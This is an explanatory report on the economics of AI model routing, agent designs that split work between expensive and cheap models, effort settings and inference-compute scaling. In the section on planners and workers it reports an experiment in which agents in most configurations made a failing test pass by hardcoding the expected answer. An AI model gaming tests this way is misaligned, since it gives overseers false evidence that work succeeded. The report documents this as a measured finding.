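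This example is persuasive partly because the valuable question also takes more work, which isn't always the case. A student stuck on a difficult proof needs a lot of computation but has nothing to buy, while someone choosing a hotel may need very little and still bring in a good commission. A router built on commercial value would give the hotel question more compute. It would still match compute to tasks, but based on the seller's income.

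OpenAI's later decisions support only part of the argument. The company did find ways to earn money from free users. In September 2025 it let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, roughly as Doug and colleagues had predicted. In February 2026 it began testing ads on the Free and Go plans, although Doug and colleagues had thought display ads unlikely. But it had removed the router from those plans two months earlier, so the advertising business didn't depend on the router.

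OpenAI says it generates answers independently of the ads and chooses the ads partly from what the user is discussing. If that is right, commercial value affects which ad appears but not which model answers. The published list of router signals contained nothing commercial either. Outsiders can't check this, but there is no direct evidence that ChatGPT ever gave more compute to people who were about to buy something. An advertising business would benefit more from unlimited chats on a very cheap model than from $50 answers, because more conversations leave more room for ads.

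### Rerouting for safety

Companies also switch models to prevent harm. In 2025 OpenAI used the GPT-5 router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. On 3 October it reported that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations equally well, and it began sending them to that model instead so that people got help faster. It did this even when the user had picked a different non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

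Free users lost this protection along with the router in December. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, their new default, scored better on safety tests. OpenAI ended ordinary switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026 but kept the right to switch models for safety. Its notice didn't name the models it would use.

In most Claude apps, Anthropic reroutes in the other direction, sending flagged cybersecurity and biology questions from Fable to older, weaker models. Anthropic says developers who use Fable through its programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, some higher-risk requests in these fields may instead be refused or face extra checks.

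Safety switches respond to dangerous requests rather than difficult ones, so their mistakes have different consequences. If an ordinary router wrongly picks the weaker model, the customer gets a worse answer and may ask again. Other people may be harmed when a safety system misses a dangerous request, so a company has good reason to accept many false alarms. Anthropic says it has substantially reduced false alarms in biology since Fable 5 came out.

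False alarms still mainly affect legitimate biologists and security teams, who pay for the best model and get an older one. They can't avoid this by choosing a model from the menu, which is Mahmood's proposed protection against routers that act against users' interests. Instead, they have to apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for adjusted safeguards.

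## Do independent routers and AI agents do the matching instead?

Independent routers and AI agents do some of the matching. Developers who build software on AI models already split work between expensive and cheap ones, often from different companies. Mostly they decide in advance which model does which kind of work, rather than having software judge how hard each request is. The largest savings have come from agents, with an expensive model planning a job and cheaper ones carrying out the parts. Independent routers attracted a lot of money in 2026, but their results in careful measurements are less impressive than the sales claims.

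### The routing business

OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, gives developers access to more than 400 models through one connection. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy it in August 2026 and announced in November that it had completed the purchase (Stripe, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price. The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* cites one report of $7.5 billion and another of more than $8 billion. A few months earlier, investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion.

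According to Stripe, OpenRouter sends each request to the best model given price, speed, reliability and the task's complexity. An independent router avoids the conflict of interest in Mahmood's game, where the lab that picks the model also pays to run it. OpenRouter (2026) promised that after its sale to Stripe, its routing would still depend only on what is best for the user. Customers have to trust that promise, though they can leave more easily than ChatGPT subscribers can. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests that routing may become a commodity.

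Mills (2026) writes in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that Meta is reportedly building a rival called Switchboard, which it may also use to cut its own AI costs. Mills also says the labs cut prices to win back customers. That is plausible, although OpenAI attributes its own cuts to efficiency.

### Whose traffic does OpenRouter see?

OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of the tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter identifies these accounts by signals such as how often they call tools, so a person may still be closely supervising some of them.

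The average price customers paid fell by 84% between January and the end of November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data. Total spending still rose 8.4-fold, because paid usage rose 52-fold. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the price drop to cached input, which is repeated text billed at a discount, and 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

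Open-weight models process the most tokens on OpenRouter. In August its five most popular models were all open-weight, and Anthropic had none in the top ten. Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models that OpenRouter's customers use. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

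These figures cover only developers and companies that buy through a marketplace. They leave out people who use the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps, and companies that buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider. A firm that has settled on Claude has little reason to go through an intermediary, so OpenRouter's customers are probably much more willing to switch models than most. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August. But Vercel attracts the same kind of customer, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

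There is also an error in the other direction, because companies that run open models on their own chips don't appear either. The financial company Revolut runs open-weight GLM models on 56 of its own Nvidia chips as the default for its engineers and keeps frontier services for exceptions (Abitbol, 2026, *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank*).

Token shares also overstate the importance of cheap models. If a firm sends 98% of its tokens to GPT-6 Luna and 2% to GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra accounts for about 62% of the bill. On OpenRouter, agents sent 79% of the tokens in November but accounted for 54% of the spending, so their tokens cost roughly a third as much as everyone else's.

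Heavy traffic through a router company also doesn't show that a router chose the model, because developers can name the model they want. In early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. That looks more like many customers settling on the same cheap default than like software choosing a model for each task. OpenRouter's own automatic router, which did far worse than GPT-5 alone in the benchmark described earlier, may account for very little of the traffic.

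### Why agents change the sums

Using the best model for everything makes sense when a request costs a few cents, but an agent's job can cost tens or thousands of dollars, so there is much more to save.

The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested used 1,200 times as many tokens as a whole conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. In their cost breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, from exploring the code to final checks. Agents also used far more tokens on OpenRouter, where the average agent request in October carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average request from a human-like account.

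If most of the bill is for reading, the way to save money is to have the expensive model read less, since having it write less saves little.

But a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap job. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 and solved the fewest problems of the eight models tested. It also kept using tokens on problems it couldn't solve, with about two million more on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million.

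Agents are also hard to budget for. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Spending more didn't reliably help. Accuracy peaked at middling cost, and the expensive runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. The models were also poor at forecasting their own token use. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and every model guessed too low. An agent that had to choose a model by first estimating how much work a job involves would be relying on a poor estimate.

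### Planners, workers and tests

Most agent systems avoid that estimate by assigning models to roles. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses one design for groups of hundreds of agents:

1. A planner, running on the strongest model, splits the goal into pieces and makes the design decisions itself.
2. It gives each piece to a worker on a faster, cheaper model, with explicit instructions.
3. The worker does only its piece, so it doesn't have to read the rest of the project's history.
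4. Other agents review the results, and a neutral agent settles conflicts when two workers have changed the same file.

The planner's context stays short because it excludes the implementation details. Each worker starts with a fresh context on its own model, which avoids the cost of moving a long conversation from one model's cache to another's.

*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) gives a rule for deciding which steps can go to a cheap model. If someone can write the acceptance check before the step runs, the step counts as labour, and the cheapest model that passes the check should do it. Otherwise it counts as judgment and belongs to the frontier model. Work that a review can't resolve moves up a tier, so the cheap model doesn't keep retrying. This is a cascade applied to the parts of a job, many of which can be tested in ways the whole job can't.

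The worker must not be able to tamper with the test. Mane set up a task where the honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer into the code, and an automatic check would have accepted all ten results.

An independent reviewer costs much less than the work it checks if it reads only the result. At Astra's price, reading a 3,000-token change costs 2.4 cents, while reading the 100,000 tokens of files that the worker consulted would cost 80 cents. A reviewer that needs all those files to judge the change will cancel most of the saving.

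### Cursor's database experiment

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) appears to show an eightfold saving from mixing models. Lin had Cursor's agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. This was separate from Cursor's earlier and better-known project, in which agents wrote a web browser over about a week. The agents rebuilding SQLite got its 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Lin graded them on a suite of millions of database queries that they had not been told about.

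| | GPT-5.5 in every role | Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| Everything else | $1,192 | $928 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |

Composer is Cursor's own cheap model. Workers used over 90% of the tokens in most runs and accounted for 97% of the difference in cost.

Lin kept the task, coordination software, hidden tests and four-hour comparison period the same. After four hours the new system's runs had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and every mix of models eventually passed them all. But the planner differed, since one run used GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus in every role with Opus and cheap workers would be cleaner. Lin did run Opus alone, but graded that run only informally and drew no conclusion about its quality.

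Lin doesn't report repeat runs either. The gap is far larger than the twofold variation that Bai and colleagues typically saw, so chance is unlikely to explain much of it. The price of the baseline is a bigger problem. Lin had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it got stuck in runaway loops, so the comparison used the older and more expensive GPT-5.5. At GPT-6.2 Sol's December 2026 prices, the same tokens would cost about $4,000. That would narrow the gap, though the mix would still cost only about a third as much, and less if its planner's price had also come down.

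The whole job cost substantially more with the stronger Fable 5 as planner than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost roughly twice as much per token but used so many fewer tokens that its planning bill was slightly smaller. Its workers, however, used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's did. Lin doesn't explain why. A customer therefore can't pick the best planner from the price list, or even from the planner's own bill.

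Coordination mattered as much as the choice of models, and cheap workers save money only if somebody has built software that limits conflicts between them. With an older version of Cursor's software, the same mixes scored between 11% and 77% after four hours. One run accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between agents in under two hours before Cursor paused it. With the new software, a run with the same model had fewer than a thousand.

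### What do routers save when someone measures?

The most informative test of a router for agents is *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026). LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, published it as a partner of Nvidia, which makes both the router and the cheap model, so LangChain has a stake in the result. The test used 145 tasks, such as customer support and incident investigation. Each task started on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small open-weight model. The router switched to Claude Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task if a third model, which judged every step, gave two bad verdicts in a row.

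| | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Router | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

The router cut costs by 74% compared with Opus but lost six points of accuracy. Compared with Nemotron alone, it cost four times as much for a gain of 2.3 points, which is smaller than the 2.7 points by which individual runs vary. Tangedipalli and Singh say they can't claim the router beat Nemotron.

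Assigning the tasks at random would have done about as well. Sending a random 21% of them to Opus and the rest to Nemotron would also cost $3.00, and at the two models' average accuracy it would get 79.5% right. Several of the router tests in the earlier section had the same disappointing result, though these tasks were easy enough for the small model that a router had little to gain. The gain might be larger on a harder set.

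The judge accounted for 21% of the router's spending, partly because it couldn't use cached input. Costs were also unpredictable, ranging from $2.16 to $3.61 across five runs with identical settings, depending on how often the judge called in Opus.

Sellers report better results, but on less evidence. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway similar to OpenRouter's, says it saved 46% on 12 tasks with no loss of quality by routing according to the phase of the work. A cheap DeepSeek model explored the code, taking 73% of the turns for a total of $0.14, and Opus 5 made the edits, taking 14% of the turns for $2.56. In a separate benchmark, LiteLLM found that its router saved least on work across a whole code repository, where bills are largest, and lost some quality on two of the tests. This finding is more believable because it doesn't help LiteLLM sell its router. Arize's *How I cut coding agent costs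 with model and harness routing* describes a daily bug-hunting agent whose cost fell from about $100 a run to between $15 and $20 after an open-weight model took over the main loop and Opus 5 became an adviser, but acknowledges that the quality of the bugs found is hard to compare.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by O'Reilly, reports results on a banking benchmark. Nambiar observed that the same instructions can lead different models to make different mistakes, and so adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The test covered three budget settings and measured success on held-out tasks, which guards against instructions that only work on the examples used to write them.

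The 7% covers only inference, not the developer's time. Suppose a frontier model costs $0.16 per task, the cheaper setup saves 93% of that, and a developer spends two weeks on the instructions at $60 an hour. The $4,800 of work would pay for itself after about 32,000 tasks. A large bank would reach that number quickly, but a small firm might never reach it, and either may have to repeat some of the work when it changes models. The method also needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. That is much easier in a benchmark, which comes with the right answers, than with real customers, who may not notice an error for weeks.

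Companies that use models but don't sell routing provide more reliable evidence, though there are few of them. Airbnb trained a small open model with about two billion effective parameters to screen content for breaches of its pricing rules. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* reported that it matched frontier models on 10,000 test examples at about 1% of the cost. The task was narrow, and Airbnb had plenty of training examples. Airbnb didn't use a router because its engineers matched the model to the task once, and that choice worked for thousands of calls a minute.

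Revolut's experience is less conclusive. After it moved engineers to GLM 5.1, the time they spent coding improved by roughly 60%, but other things changed too and nobody isolated the model's effect. Abitbol's explanation is that engineers saved their tokens for difficult coding when Revolut capped spending on Claude Code, and a cheap model let them also use AI on the email and paperwork that caused most of the delay.

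### Will cheap open models push the labs out?

Open-weight models are already close enough to frontier models for a lot of routine work. Nemotron came within about eight points of Opus on LangChain's tasks. Mane found that an open model with 27 billion weights came close to a frontier model at making a change that someone had already described, but was bad at checking its own work. The same isn't true of planning. All four of Cursor's planners were closed frontier models.

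That division costs the labs a lot of revenue. In LangChain's test, Opus brought in $11.45 per run when it did everything and about $2.05 when the router used it only for the hard parts. In Cursor's test, the cheap workers cost $411 in total, compared with $9,373 for GPT-5.5 workers, so a lab whose own small model won all of that work would recover less than a twentieth of the revenue. A lab that is short of chips might reasonably leave such work to others.

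So far the labs have done the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic cut the price of their smallest models to ten cents per million input tokens, and at that price they can compete. With caching, the programming job from earlier sections would cost about $1.20 on GPT-6 Luna, or 2.4 cents per million tokens, a sixth of the average price on OpenRouter. A cheap tier also means customers don't have to open an account with a rival, which may be worth more to a lab than what it earns on the tokens.

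Competing on price hasn't yet won the labs the top places on OpenRouter. In early December the three most used models were all open-weight. The highest-ranked closed model, in fourth place, was Claude Opus 5.5, which costs 40 times as much as Luna per token. If customers elsewhere also use the labs' models for work that needs judgment and buy routine work from whoever is cheapest, the labs will find their smallest models the hardest to justify. A small model that goes unrevised for several generations would be an early sign that a lab had stopped competing for routine work. Google's Flash-Lite is the nearest candidate, though it may just be the last model due for an update.

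## Could one model with adjustable effort replace several sizes?

A lab that stopped making small models could still sell cheap answers by running its large model with less thinking. If that worked well enough, each lab would need only one model with an effort setting, and the prediction that they will all sell a range would be wrong. Part of this has already happened, and adjustable effort can probably replace some middle tiers. It can't replace the cheapest tier, because a large model costs far more to run than a small one even with thinking turned off.

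### What OpenAI merged and what it kept

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI listed six versions of the model: a fast one with a mini version, a thinking one with mini and nano versions, and a "pro" setting that used extra computation in parallel. OpenAI wrote that it planned to integrate these capabilities into a single model "in the near future".

ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers got that single model a year later, with GPT-5.6 Sol and its slider for thinking time. But OpenAI kept selling models of different sizes. The 2025 list had three sizes, if the fast and thinking models were about equally big (OpenAI didn't say), and the current range has four.

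There are good reasons to use one model with adjustable effort instead of a router and several sizes. A router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has tried it, whereas a single model can gauge the difficulty as it works. A lab with one model also doesn't have to divide its chips between several models and keep spare capacity for each. It could still separate customers by what they will pay, by charging more for higher effort.

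### What the effort setting does

OpenAI and Anthropic both name their five effort levels low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Within each level the model still adjusts its thinking to the request, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple factual question at once and think at length about a tricky bug. The level changes how readily and how deeply it thinks. At low it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at high it thinks on most requests that would benefit. At max there is no limit on the length of its thinking, but it still may not think at all. In agent work, the model usually does most of its reasoning right after a new instruction and may skip it on steps that only process a tool's output.

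The effort setting also affects the steps an agent takes. At lower effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. But Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts at low effort, its smallest model, Haiku 5.5, is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. So a model judging difficulty for itself can still make the mistakes that routers make, though it has more information to work with.

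The same effort level can mean a different amount of thinking on different models. Anthropic, for example, calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, and it tells customers to test every level again when they change models. The default is medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high on Anthropic's other models, so a customer who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level goes from high to medium.

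Changing effort mid-conversation is usually cheaper than changing models, but only if the change preserves the cache. In a demonstration by Anthropic, lowering effort from medium to low for a whole request made the model reprocess 3,546 cached tokens. With 100,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, reprocessing would cost $1.00, compared with $0.02 for rereading from the cache. Newer Claude models also let customers attach a change of effort to a single message, which keeps the cache.

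### What low effort still costs

Effort changes how many tokens a model writes. Size sets the price of every token, including the ones the model reads.

The request with 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens from the earlier calculations costs $0.16 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If low effort cut the output to 200 tokens, the cost would fall to $0.088, which is 44 times the cost of the original request on GPT-6 Luna. Even with no output, Astra would cost 40 times as much as Luna, because input tokens account for half of Astra's original cost. The spelling fix is an even weaker case for a single model, because it involves hardly any thinking that lower effort could remove.

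Lowering the effort level also doesn't make a model generate tokens faster. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* measured 45 to 49 tokens per second at all five levels. Small models are often faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, the fastest Haiku setting reached 109 tokens per second, against 65 for Fable. A customer who needs a long text quickly therefore has a reason to want a small model even if price doesn't matter.

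A model that never learned a fact in training can't recover it by thinking longer, though it may be able to look it up. When Anthropic released Fable 5 as its new top tier in June, the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It ranked only 15th on how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing.

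### When long thinking makes up for size

The best-known early test is by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition maths problems. The small model could use extra computation either to revise its own answer repeatedly or to write many solutions while a second model scored the individual steps. They trained models specially for revising and for scoring.

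The comparison had to give both models the same total compute. A model with M times as many weights costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token to run. The small model saves the difference in training and can spend it on thinking, so for equal compute it can use

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times as many tokens per question as the large one, where R is the number of tokens the model writes over its lifetime divided by the number in its training text. The factor of 3 is there because training takes about three times as much computation per token as answering. With M = 14, the three cases they tested work out like this:

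| R | How much longer the small model can think |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped it very little, and the large model did better. Heavy use also favoured the large model, except on easy questions, because the compute saved by training a smaller model was then spread over many more answers. Snell and colleagues expected many commercial services to see heavy use, and the labs that sell today's model ranges presumably do.

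The test favored the small model in two ways. To sort the questions by difficulty, Snell and colleagues had the small model try each one 2,048 times, but they left that computation out of the comparison. They also had the large model answer without any extra thinking. In 2026 large models think too, so the practical choice is between a small model thinking for a long time and a large one thinking briefly.

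*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) took the idea much further. A model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a similar set of 500 maths problems, and a model with seven billion beat OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Both results come from maths tests where each problem has a single correct answer, and the method relies on an extra model to score the steps of each solution. Nothing similar is available for most office work, where the hard part is often judging whether the result is any good.

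### Score against cost in 2026

Artificial Analysis now tests leading models at each effort level. Its cost per task is the total bill for running its Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks, whether or not the model got them right, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains. These are its current results for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts |
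|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

Going from low to medium effort takes 77% more tokens and adds nine points, while going from high to max more than doubles the tokens and adds two points. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2 describes a similar curve, where high effort provides most of the gain and the settings above it add uneven gains.

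The cost per task runs from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max, a factor of about 4.4, according to Artificial Analysis. For Fable 5.1, it ranged from $2.37 to $7.63, a factor of about three. Even at its lowest setting, Fable cost eleven times as much as Haiku 4.5 ($0.21). Haiku's best score was far lower, 17 against 53, so the price difference matters only to customers whose tasks Haiku can do.

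(Artificial Analysis revises the index often, and scores from different months don't compare. GPT-6 Astra's went from 61 to 53 to 57.)

The best evidence for the single-model idea comes from September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no other model was both better and cheaper than Astra at any of its five effort levels. Those levels ranged from $0.82 to $3.26 per task on the index of the time, and within that range a customer could have used Astra alone and adjusted its effort. On coding, Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, but it used a third as many at max effort. It cost only about 15% more per task and scored seven points higher.

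Low effort must also have cut Astra's input. At max effort it wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.35 at $50 per million tokens. If effort changed only the output, each task would still have cost at least $1.91 at low effort, but it cost $0.82. The agent probably took fewer steps and so reread its history less often. Effort therefore affects cost more for agents than for single questions, where the input is fixed.

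Taking fewer steps can hurt performance, though. On a test built from real occupational tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with Sol's 45, and scored about 45 Elo points lower (Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons).

A smaller model at high effort can also cost more than a larger one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 at max effort cost $2.29 per task, about 15% more than the larger Opus 4.8, and scored two or three points lower. It matched or slightly beat Opus on long office projects but trailed it on knowledge and hard reasoning, including a physics test on which Sonnet got 17%. That fits Snell and colleagues' finding that extra thinking helps least on the hardest questions. However, the $2.29 figure uses Sonnet's full price, and with the one-third promotional discount then on offer, the same tokens would have cost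 about a quarter less than Opus.

Differences between labs and between releases can be larger than either effect. In April, GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at max for a quarter of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). A customer could not have got that saving by adjusting Opus's effort.

### Choosing the model and the thinking time together

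If both settings matter, software could choose them at the same time. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *R2-ROUTER*, built a router that does this. Ordinary routers assign each model one expected quality and one expected cost per request, so they often rule out a large model as too expensive. Xue and colleagues' router also considers what the large model could do with a short answer. It picks the model M and token budget b with the highest value of

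(1 − λ) × Q(x, M, b) − λ × C(b)

where Q is the predicted quality on request x, C is the cost of that many tokens on that model, and λ sets how much cost matters, as in the routing formula described earlier.

That formula chose between Luna, Sol and Astra for a four-word question about a contract. Suppose Astra could answer in 100 tokens instead of 400, which would cut its cost from 2.08 cents to 0.88 but lower its chance of being right from 100% to 97%. At λ = 0.2, the short Astra answer would score 0.691 against 0.670 for Sol, the middle tier, so the formula would send the request to Astra instead. At λ = 0.5, where cost matters most, the short answer would score 0.273, below Luna's 0.394. Over half of the 0.88 cents pays for reading the question, and limiting the length of the answer can't reduce that part.

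To train the router, Xue and colleagues collected answers to 30,968 questions from 15 open models, with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights, at 16 length settings. For most settings, they told the model to stay within a limit of between 10 and 4,000 tokens and cut off anything longer. Another model graded the answers, and the router learned to predict the grade for each combination of model and length setting.

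The new router matched the quality of earlier routers at a quarter to a fifth of the cost. Telling the models to be concise didn't help an ordinary router catch up, because it still rated large models as expensive and avoided them. On a separate benchmark with an answer key, using a pool that included models with adjustable thinking budgets, the new router scored 71.6 and its best rival 66.9.

This is decent evidence that a large model on a short budget can beat a smaller one at a similar cost. It doesn't show how well one model would do alone, because the router always had several models to choose from. The test also covered only single questions, not agent tasks. The newest Claude models accept only an effort level, not a thinking budget in tokens, and an effort level doesn't fix the cost. A router for them would have to estimate from past requests what each level costs on each kind of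 request.

### Does the top tier earn its price on hard work?

So far the question has been whether a large model can do a small one's job cheaply. The opposite question is whether a cheaper tier at full effort can do the top tier's job. The Remote Labor Index is a good place to look, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In November Anthropic published these scores:

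| Model | Price per million tokens | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 17.9% |

Opus finished about half as many projects as Fable 5.2, even though Opus ran at its highest effort setting and Fable 5.2 ran only at high.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the models used. If both used as many as the earlier programming job (50 million in, mostly cached, and one million out), Fable would cost $69.50 per attempt and Opus $39.50. Each successful project would then cost $168 on Fable and $185 on Opus. If someone also spent an hour at $60 checking each attempt, those costs would rise to $314 and $467. On work this hard, the top tier seems worth its higher price.

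Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ in age as well as tier. Fable 5.1 was also a top-tier model, at $10 and $50, but Opus 5.5, which came out later and cost 40% as much, beat it on nearly every test in Anthropic's table. Customers who bought the top tier between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 therefore paid more for worse results. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, within one tier, is also larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. That gap probably reflects both size and about two more months of progress, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each contributed. A fair test would compare two sizes from the same release.

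The gap is also unusually wide on this index. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 45.5%, and Opus was slightly ahead in head-to-head ratings of office work. Anthropic's scores come from the company selling the models, but its advice to start with Opus for everyday work is easier to believe because it sends customers to the cheaper product.

### Which tiers could effort absorb?

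Moving from low to max effort raised the bill about three- to fourfold in the tests of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A customer can often get a similar bill from two neighbouring tiers by adjusting the effort if their prices differ by less than that, but not if they differ by much more.

| Neighbouring tiers | Ratio of token prices |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2 |
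| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna | 10 |

By this rough rule, Sonnet and Terra are the tiers that adjustable effort could most easily replace. Opus at low effort might do much of Sonnet's work at a similar cost, and Sol at low effort might do much of Terra's. But the rule compares only cost, not quality, and the test results for Astra and Fable may not hold for smaller models.

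Astra and Sol are a borderline case. In November, Artificial Analysis found that the 6.2 versions of Astra and Sol together offered most of the best available combinations of score and cost. If Astra's effort setting could cover that whole range, Sol would have added little, so the second size is probably still useful for now.

A larger model at low effort cannot replace Haiku or Luna, except perhaps Haiku on prompts over 100,000 tokens. Haiku's price is higher on those prompts, which makes it only four times cheaper than Sonnet. Anthropic tells customers who run Haiku at the two highest effort levels to compare it with Sonnet on performance, cost and speed, and on long prompts that comparison could well favour Sonnet. For short, simple requests in bulk, no effort setting on a larger model comes close to replacing the small models. The bigger threat to them is the cheap open-weight competition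 described in the previous section.

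## Does spending more compute on each task keep buying ability?

More inference compute usually improves a model's results, but each further gain costs several times as much as the last, and on many tasks the gains eventually stop. So far, new models have cut the cost of matching old results so quickly that rising bills don't seem to have slowed progress much. Toby Ord makes the best-known argument that they eventually will, starting from a type of chart that is easy to misread.

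### What a straight line hides

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a school maths competition. The score rose in a straight line as the model used more compute per answer, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied compute by the same factor. Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such a line means compute has to grow exponentially to keep the gains steady.

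Ord estimates that using 100 times as much inference raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. At that rate, each 20-point gain multiplies the cost by about 4.6. If a score of 20% costs one cent per question, 40% costs about 5 cents, 60% about 22 cents and 80% a dollar. GPT-6 Astra's effort settings follow a similar pattern, with the last few points costing the most.

Running an ordinary model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer also produces a straight line on such a chart, so the line doesn't show that a reasoning model is doing anything cleverer. Ord guessed that o1 was, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the company had left the numbers off the compute axis.

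OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, where o1 had reached 32%. The high-compute version of o3 spent about $3,000 on each puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for $3. Ord assumed costs would fall about fourfold a year, so o3's result would take about five years to become economical.

### How much came from longer answers?

Labs make a reasoning model by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model's scores may then rise because it makes better use of the same number of tokens, or because it has learned to use many more tokens productively.

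In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated these two effects for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 fell below that line. Ord assumed this older model was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7.

| Test | Points gained at the same length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
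|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, and the lab pays for those tokens at every use. Suppose a lab spends $100 million training a model and another $100 million running it. Ord estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training, or $1 million here. If every answer then takes 30 times as many tokens, the cost of running the model rises to $3 billion, and it rises further with more customers.

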